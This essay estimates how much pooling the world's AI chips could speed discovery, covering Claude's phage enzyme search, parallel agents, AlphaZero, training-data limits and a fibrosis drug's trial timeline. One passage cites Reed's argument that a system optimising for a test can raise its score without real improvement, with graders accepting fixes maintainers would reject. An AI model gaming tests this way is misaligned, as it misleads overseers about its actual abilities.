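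One report described a system that Anthropic named ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of a reverse transcriptase enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. An agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software could easily have missed the repeats, because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance.

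Nobody knows what ART does. The repeats produce short RNA molecules, which made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Anthropic's scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active, and no experiment has shown that the system can edit genes.

The search used 215.6 million tokens across 949 agent sessions in 21.5 hours, or about 2,800 tokens per second. At 68 tokens per second, the standard speed of Claude Fable 5, about 40 agents writing nonstop could have produced that many tokens. So either few of the sessions ran at once, or the agents spent most of their time waiting for programs to finish.

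### The objection from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

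Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later told CNN "it is essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes "only high-level direction from our scientists", and the technical report says the search itself ran without human intervention. After the search, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

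Outsiders can't settle the question while Mestre's work is unpublished, but Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude recognised the pattern in the data. The session transcripts record the agent examining the DNA directly, and the researchers found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Earlier knowledge may still have influenced where the agents looked. If it did, the 21.5 hours leave out part of the time the discovery took.

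They also leave out the work that comes next. In a widely shared post summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. A thousand more agents could look for similar clusters, but somebody would still have to test each one in a laboratory.

### How many agents W could run

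Memory limits the number of agents more than arithmetic does. Suppose half of an H100's 80 gigabytes holds its share of the model's weights and the other half holds the stored results for the agents' texts. With Llama 3.1 405B, an agent with a 128,000-token text needs about 32 gigabytes for those results, so each chip has room for 1.25 agents.

To write one more token for every agent, the chip has to read its whole memory once, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each agent therefore writes about 40 tokens per second, and each chip produces 50. If the rest of the world's chips have similar memory for their computing power, then

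agents on W = 40 million × 1.25 = 50 million

and together they write 2 billion tokens per second. A leading developer with 6 million H100e could run 7.5 million agents.

Shorter texts or more compact storage would raise these numbers a lot. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with leading models, and billions with efficient open models. Those chips probably amount to about three times W, so 50 million is near the top of the range for leading models when that range is scaled down to W.

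If each agent does an hour of human work in an hour, 50 million agents working around the clock do 1.2 billion hours of work a day. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 600,000 working years every day.

Other ways of converting chips into workers give different answers. The newsletter writer caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens a month. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compares the tokens OpenAI could produce with the number a person processes in a day, and gets about 7 million workers. That estimate is based on roughly 480,000 H100s, according to *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?* by Fighter's World.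 Epoch AI also cites an older method, which assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

| Basis of the estimate, scaled to W | Working years per day |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the brain | 100,000 |
| 57.6 million tokens per worker per month | 250,000 |
| 50 million agents, an hour's work per hour | 600,000 |
| Half an H100-hour per hour of expert work | 960,000 |
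| Epoch AI's tokens per worker | 2.3 million |

The middle figure equals the output of 150 million full-time workers, about 15% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. It applies only to tasks the models can do, and only if there are 50 million separate tasks worth doing.

The DNA search could have used that many agents. At an average of 227,000 tokens per session, W could run a separate session for each of the 1.9 billion protein clusters in two and a half days, while a leading developer would need about 17 days. Pooling gives the full 6.7-fold gain here because no session has to wait for another.

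### Many attempts at one problem

Agents can also all try the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 1,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but 950 attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success. The table compares this with the chance if every agent that a leading developer or W could run made one attempt.

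| Chance per attempt | 950 attempts | 7.5 million (one developer) | 50 million (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 53% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 7% | 39% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.7% | 5% |

Pooling makes a big difference only for problems in a narrow range of difficulty. A single developer would almost certainly solve easier problems anyway, and W would probably fail on harder ones. Within that range, the developer could match W's chances by running its agents for 6.7 times as long.

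The formula overestimates how often copies of one model will succeed, because they have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model attempt a set of real software repairs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every repair had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them.

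The chance of success varies from problem to problem, so the correct formula averages over the problems:

share solved = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts on half the problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, so the simple formula predicts that 50 attempts at each problem would solve 99.5% of them. They would actually solve about 50%, and 50 million attempts at each would solve no more. Using different models, or giving the copies different starting ideas, may help more than adding copies.

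A correct answer is also useful only if the system can recognise it. Software tests and proof checkers can do this reliably and with little computation. When correct answers are rare, a less reliable check can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. For example, if 1 in 1,000 of a million attempts succeeds, a check that passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will pass 1,000 correct answers and 9,990 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the answers that pass are correct. More attempts increase both numbers but don't change the percentage.

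When the system has no way to check answers, it can take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If the errors of N answers have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging answers from either 950 or 50 million copies is about as good as averaging 10 independent answers.

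### One agent against a team

Agents in a team divide up a task, criticise each other's answers or pass along intermediate results. Teams often score higher than single agents, but they usually also use more computing power, so a fair test has to give both the same amount.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require combining several facts in order. They gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. When one agent summarises a text for another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text did, and it usually contains less. An agent that can read the whole text and use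 it perfectly therefore gains nothing from another agent's summary. Real models use long texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this problem is severe or when the teams have more compute.

*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from several studies and finds more mixed evidence. In one set, teams beat a single chain of thought in 42% of comparisons, but they beat self-consistency in only 25% and scored 4.1 points lower on average. This comparison is unfair to the teams because it uses the best score reported for self-consistency across many entries. In another set, where both sides used similar compute, debate between agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and a "mixture of agents", which merges several agents' answers, beat it by 2.7. Because self-consistency already uses many copies of a model, these results suggest that communication between the copies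 adds little on such tasks and sometimes lowers scores.

The type of task can matter much more than these averages suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 180 configurations, using the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, every team design did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

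Financial analysis splits well because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, each step uses up materials and produces new ones, so an agent can't plan the next step without knowing exactly which materials the last one left. Dividing such a task among agents adds messages but doesn't let any step happen sooner. Each handover can also lose information. If each one preserves everything important 95% of the time, ten in a row do so only about 60% of the time.

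### What it costs to keep agents informed

The number of tokens needed to share information grows quickly with the size of the team. If all 949 sessions in the DNA search had read everything the others produced, they would have read about 200 billion tokens, almost a thousand times as many as the whole search used. Even if each session had read only a 500-token summary of every other session, it would have read 474,000 tokens, twice what an average session used for its own work.

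A hierarchy avoids most of this reading. Suppose each coordinator reads 500-token reports from 100 agents and writes one report of the same length for the level above. Four levels are enough for 50 million agents. Writing four reports in a row at 40 tokens per second takes 50 seconds, so a thousand rounds of reports would take about 14 hours. The work itself and sending instructions back down would take additional time.

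But the coordinator at the top reads only 50,000 tokens per round, or one token for every thousand agents. That is plenty if one agent has found a proof that a computer can check, since each level can pass it on. If the solution depends on combining small details from millions of agents, 50,000 tokens is far too few, because the coordinators below have to decide what to leave out before anyone knows which details matter.

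## AlphaZero and language models: learning when data is free and when it is scarce

Fifty million agents can try fifty million things at once, but they learn from this only if they can find out which attempts worked. In a board game, a computer can check this instantly from the rules, using almost no computing power. In most other work, a system has to rely on records people have left or wait for real-world results.

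### How AlphaZero learned chess

In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games and no advice on strategy. The program taught itself by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters and improves in a loop:

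1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its move from them.
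3. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The following games use the updated network.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the parameters, θ, small. The network gradually learns to see at a glance what previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better guesses.

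DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In nine hours they completed 44 million games and 700,000 updates, with 4,096 positions per update. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the 2016 world champion chess program, after four hours and 300,000 updates. The fully trained version then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The fixed limit of one minute per move probably handicapped Stockfish a little, since it normally varies the time it spends on each move.

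By rated speed, those 5,000 chips equal about 230 H100s. W has roughly 170,000 times as much computing power and could play all 44 million games at once, in a few seconds. But all those games would come from the same untrained network. AlphaZero had to make its updates one after another, and it made about 22 per second. If a faster machine took 5 milliseconds per update, the 700,000 updates would still take about an hour, so W would learn chess perhaps nine times as fast. Larger batches might reduce the number of updates, within the limits that apply to any training run.

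### Why the rules of chess are enough

AlphaZero could simulate games exactly, using the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. Simulated chess has the same rules as real chess, so whatever the program learned in simulation also held in real games. Each game took only a few seconds on one chip.

The rules fit on a few pages, yet they determine which moves are good in every possible position. By playing games, AlphaZero worked out consequences of these rules without any outside information, which is why computation could take the place of experience.

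Driving has no such rulebook. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars also developed through repeated practice, but over decades instead of hours. Safety and practical problems limited how quickly each round could happen.

### The supply of human writing

Pre-training has no simulator either, because no set of rules can generate what people would have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much text exists, starting from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, it gives a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

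Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10 to 40% of it without much loss, and that training on the good part repeatedly could be worth having up to five times as much of it. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of this work, gives the range as an 80% interval.

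As of the end of 2026, developers have not run out of training text. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. But good text is scarce. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. It attributes the steady pace of overall progress in 2025 to other techniques developers had found, such as reinforcement learning.

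Pooling the world's chips would bring the limit much closer. The three-month run on W would need 560 trillion tokens, 1.4 times the effective stock. A leading developer's own three-month run would need about 215 trillion, which is still within the stock. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 1,650 trillion tokens, though their content differs from that of text.

### How far computation can stretch the text

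The simplest response to scarce data is to train on the same text several times. The gains eventually stop, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that too much repetition does harm. Its experiments covered hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and up to 16 passes through the data. Large models memorised repeated text sooner than small ones. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, removed about 70% of this overfitting.

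Many developers use four passes over the training data as a rule of thumb. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that this suits models with about 3 billion parameters and the usual amount of data, and that larger models should repeat their data fewer times. The finding about larger models extrapolates from a fitted formula. If it holds, a system training an enormous model on a fixed dataset would have less room to make up for limited data by repeating it.

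*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments on what unlimited computing power could achieve with just 200 million tokens of training data. The best recipe combined repetition, strong regularisation (measures against memorising), larger models and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. In the limit of unlimited size, it matched the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data. The fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more data, but the experiments were tiny compared with a leading model's training.

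Theory gives a similar figure. The Chinchilla formula estimates a model's loss as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other symbols are constants. When a developer balances N and D in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would make the parameter term vanish, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss. With β = 0.28, that allows 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rounds this to ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay.

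With known methods, infinite computing power would improve a language model roughly as much as five to ten times as much text would. Giving a leading developer seven times as many chips can provide only part of that improvement.

### Training on a model's own output

A model can also write its own training text, called synthetic data. W's 50 million agents, writing a combined 2 billion tokens per second, would produce 400 trillion tokens in two and a third days. Would a successor learn anything from them?

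Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that it would not if it did nothing but imitate. Let Q be the probabilities the old model gives to different texts, and R those of its successor. If the successor trains on samples from Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

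Copies get worse when each generation of a model learns only from a limited number of samples from the one before. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two random outputs differ. With N samples, each generation loses on average 1/N of this variety. With 1,000 samples per generation, only 37% would remain after 1,000 generations.

Outside data can correct this, even if its share shrinks each round. Suppose it makes up half of the data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. After 99 rounds, the outside share has fallen to 1%, and the error has fallen to 1% of its original size. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

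These results have narrow assumptions. The first requires perfect training on unlimited samples, and the loss of variety comes from a simple model of resampling, not from experiments with neural networks. Neither includes a step that selects the better outputs. AlphaZero generated all its own games and still improved, because the rules decided who won. A proof checker or a measurement of a program's running time can also identify better outputs. Zenil and colleagues accept these cases and think leading developers' current systems already combine language models with such tools. Their result rules out improvement through pure self-imitation, which few developers rely on.

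In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. Formal proof checkers were the most reliable way to check answers, and having a model assess its own work was the least reliable.

### What one attempt can teach

In reinforcement learning on real tasks, the model often learns only whether an attempt passed or failed. If its chance of success is p, the result carries on average at most

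H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. At p = 0.5, an attempt carries exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, and a failure carries almost no information because it was expected. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt. The last column shows how long one agent would need per bit if each attempt took a day.

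| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Time per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 day |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2 days |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 12 days |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 days |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 128 years |

Text carries far more information by this measure. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that each token can provide up to 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 by the end. If 50 million agents each spent a day on a task with a success rate of 0.001, the results would carry at most 570,000 bits, about as much as a long novel at 3 bits per token.

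AlphaZero avoided very low success rates because its opponent was always as good as it was. A language model relies on pre-training to get started instead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that RL's few bits are also unusually valuable. Pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, including many irrelevant to success at a task, while RL rewards only success. This would explain why a strong model can improve noticeably in as few as ten updates, although RL could never teach it language from scratch. Millidge calls the argument speculative, but it fits what developers see.

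If every attempt lasts a day and each update has to wait for the results, ten updates take ten days and three hundred take most of a year. Running more agents makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait. Overlapping the attempts could save time, but Millidge reports that training on results from an outdated version of the model is often unstable.

How much pooling helps also depends on how the agent spends its time. Running the model faster can shorten the time spent thinking, but not the time spent waiting for customers or a chemical reaction.

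Mathematics comes close to the ideal conditions of chess, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean without a human judge. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system would almost never prove such a theorem in one blind attempt, so it would learn almost nothing from failing. It can succeed more often by splitting the work into smaller lemmas, each of which Lean can check separately.

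### Could a fast mind learn physics from a falling apple?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that a great deal can be learned from very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, stars begin to flicker and send humanity one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4.2 million bits form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and in between, scientists work out what kind of universe could have produced them. By the third picture, they have a good theory of that universe's physics.

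Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information from his senses. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would think of general relativity and take it seriously by the third frame, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis".

The usual reply is that computation can't supply information that the data lack. The data-processing inequality, which also limits what one agent's summary can tell another, makes this precise. If M is the unknown law, D the observations, B the background knowledge and Y whatever the reasoner concludes, then

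information in Y about M ≤ information in D and B about M

Yudkowsky accepts such a limit. In his version, one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He thinks human learners are nowhere near this limit.

An example from Zenil and colleagues shows how both sides can be right. Suppose an object sits in one of 1,024 places on a list. The full list contains 10 bits of information about where the object is. A learner with time to inspect only half the places gets 5.5 bits on average. More computing power lets it inspect the rest and get all 10 bits, but after that, further thought reveals nothing more about the object.

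The reasoner in Yudkowsky's story could not tell from the video of the falling apple that general relativity is better than Newton's theory. In the first three frames of an ordinary webcam video, the apple falls about 2 centimetres. General relativity changes that predicted distance by less than one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, and one pixel covers about a millimetre. The reasoner could invent relativity from mathematics alone, as Yudkowsky says, but it would need other observations, such as Mercury's orbit, to test it against Newton's theory.

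The ideal reasoner also needs unlimited computing power. It uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. If testing a program took one operation, W could try all programs of up to about 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, in a year. A leading developer could already reach 97 bits, so pooling all the world's chips would add less than 3 bits. A real system would need shortcuts to find good theories, as human scientists do.

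### A human lifetime of learning

People show that better learning is possible. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which W could perform in 25 seconds at its peak rate. The estimate depends on how one converts brain activity into arithmetic and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

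A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much computation as a person's brain does in a lifetime, but the difference in data is far larger. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, so the model's 18 trillion is 90,000 times as many. On these figures, the brain does about 900 times as much computation per token as the model does. A learning method that used computation in this way could turn W's abundant arithmetic into better sample efficiency, but nobody knows how to build one. Making current models larger improves their sample efficiency far too little to match the brain's.

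Some researchers think such comparisons are unfair to the machines. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already has almost two decades of experience. Patel estimates that counting sight and the other senses could raise a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and a few thousandfold. But people who are blind or deaf from birth receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent. Patel also notes that educated people can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while models still need large amounts of expert data for each new skill.

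Davidson and colleagues think software could eventually make training about 10^13 times as efficient, because human learning is far from ideal. They describe this as a rough estimate. Part of the estimated gain comes from assuming a future training run of 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times the computation in a human lifetime. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that part is only a factor of 100.

### Can money buy the missing data?

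Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing, according to the news site Transformer. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects money to solve the data shortage, and told the site that "the market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects the search for data to stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

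In Davidson's view, which Forethought sets out in detail, AI would first automate AI research, where developers can observe every task and test solutions on the spot. It would then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. AlphaZero is part of the evidence that such an algorithm could transfer to other work. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same algorithm to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Once the new algorithm existed, 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job. Firms that feared losing their secrets could sell the data at a high price or have an AI trained for their use alone.

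This side concedes that there would be some delays. When AI invents new methods, it will no longer have millions of human-written explanations to learn from. The data also gets harder to improve once the AI is better than the experts who supply it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the research phase.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects that for most tasks the useful data do not exist. The internet has plenty of programs, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. A more efficient learner still can't learn from data that nobody has recorded, and a simulation can't show how millions of customers will react to a product before they have seen it.

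Reed also doubts that an isolated system could tell whether its new learning algorithm was any good. It would have to rely on tests, and a system that optimises for a test can raise its score without getting better at the underlying task. In one comparison he cites, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepted.

For common jobs, Davidson's plan looks affordable. Recording 1,000 people in each of 1,000 occupations for four months would cost about $33 billion at $100,000 per person per year, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in a year. Each occupation would yield about 300 years of practice. That is enough for a learner that needs 50 times as much practice as a person to master a job that people learn in six years. Today's models often need far more, so the plan depends on the new learning algorithm, which has little precedent.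 Reed thinks most past gains in efficiency came from better data, and Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

Expertise can also be scarce in the short run. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions. He told Transformer that the supply of top specialists to hire is limited, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

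Money helps least when it takes years to find out whether a decision was right. It can pay for more people to record their work at the same time, but no number of four-month recordings will show how a decision turns out after five years. A thousand drug researchers with cameras could record a lot of laboratory work in four months, but they would finish hardly any drugs in that time.

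## A drug trial and a chip factory: learning that waits on physical processes

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. The approved drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, took 18 months to find a new target for treating the disease and design a molecule that acts on it, using AI for both. If everything goes to plan, the drug, rentosertib, will reach patients in 2030, more than nine years later.

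### From a target to a Phase 3 trial

In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), a program called PandaOmics searched for targets by combining data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grants and trial records. Its top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would block TNIK.

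Chemists then had to synthesize the best of the proposed molecules and test them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but liver extracts broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved. Fixing these problems took further rounds of design and testing. In February 2021 the company chose the molecule it would develop. According to Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), the work up to that point had cost about $2.6 million.

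Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this stage at 2.5 to 4 years, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts it at 3 to 5 years. By these estimates, AI saved between 1 and 3.5 years, although nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison.

Human testing began in November 2021, when eight volunteers in Australia received a tiny dose. Phase 1 trials then tested the drug's safety in healthy people for up to seven days. The first test of its effect on patients was Phase 2a, in which 71 people in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Recruitment began in April 2023 and the last follow-up visit was in August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*.

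The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). Combining the two intervals gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a rough interval from −10 to 250, so the result is promising but could still be due to chance.

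Phase 3 is meant to settle the question with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026 and hopes for approval four years later, in September 2030. That date and the other planned dates below come from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
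| Further laboratory and animal tests | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| First human trials, preparing Phase 2a | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Analysis, preparing Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 recruitment | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 26 |
| Following the last patients, first results | November 2028 to December 2029 (planned) | 13 |
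| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 |

Only the first stage is clearly faster with AI. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that once a project has its candidate molecule, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

### If the thinking took no time

The whole programme takes 133 months, or about 11 years. If an AI could complete the first stage instantly, 115 months would remain. That assumption is generous, because the first stage included a good deal of laboratory work. If the analysis, the preparations for Phase 3 and the regulator's review also took no time, the programme would still last 81 months, or nearly seven years. By Amdahl's formula, unlimited thinking speed would make the programme only 1.6 times as fast.

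Much of the remaining time goes to finding patients. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each would recruit one patient every four months. The Phase 2a sites recruited at about the same rate. With 500 sites, Phase 3 recruitment would take less than three months instead of 26.

There are enough patients for this in principle. Ren and colleagues cite a US incidence of 6.8 cases per 100,000 people a year, or about 23,000 new patients annually. But patients have to meet the trial's criteria and accept the chance of getting a placebo. With more money, the trial could open more sites, and an AI could search medical records for suitable patients and prepare the paperwork.

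The 52 weeks of treatment are harder to shorten, although a larger trial can replace part of them. Suppose the drug slows the loss of lung capacity by a constant amount, δ, per year. After t years, the treated and untreated groups differ by δt on average. If individual patients vary by σ, random differences between the group averages shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so

patients needed ∝ (σ / δt)²

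Halving the treatment time therefore requires four times as many patients. A 12-week trial would need about 6,000 patients, about 19 times the 320 needed for a 52-week trial. This assumes that the benefit builds up steadily and that σ stays the same.

Adding patients to a trial can't reveal a harm that hasn't happened yet. In Phase 2a, liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. If a drug begins to damage the liver in the eighth month, a 12-week trial will miss the damage, even with a million patients. It also won't show that a benefit fades after six months.

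Some of the earlier steps have minimum times too. In Phase 1, researchers raised the dose in stages so they could check each group before giving the next group a higher dose. In one animal test, rats inhaled the drug for three weeks, starting a week after researchers injured the rats' lungs. International guidelines normally call for a nine-month animal study before people take a drug for longer than six months.

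The early human trials can run alongside that nine-month study. Adding a month for the rats and a year for Phase 3 gives a minimum of about 22 months, one-sixth of the planned total. Reaching that minimum would require instant thinking, instant paperwork and enough patients ready to start on the same day. The world's AI chips could help with the thinking and paperwork, but most of the time savings would have to come from hospitals and patients.

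### Better experiments, simulation and earlier signs

There is some evidence that a much more capable AI could get by with fewer experiments. Insilico Medicine says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme and chooses a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average. Conventional programmes often make thousands of molecules. Insilico's figures are self-reported, but they cover many projects, and the company had chosen 31 candidates by July 2026.

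Choosing better drugs to test could save even more time by avoiding failed trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human testing are never approved. If an AI doubled the success rate to 20%, a company would need an average of five attempts per approved drug instead of ten. With enough money, the company could run those attempts at the same time, but each would take as long as before.

An AI can sometimes test its predictions against past data instead of waiting for new results. Ren and colleagues describe training PandaOmics on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies later pursued. This gives quick feedback, but the companies' interest in a target doesn't show that it leads to a working drug.

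Simulation can also replace some laboratory work. Before testing the drug, Ren and colleagues used data from single cells to simulate switching off TNIK in the cells that produce scar tissue. The simulation pointed to a plausible mechanism, but they still needed experiments in cells and animals to check it. Experiments are also needed to find problems like the poor solubility of the early molecules. A program can predict such properties only as well as the available measurements allow, and a new kind of molecule may behave unlike anything in the data.

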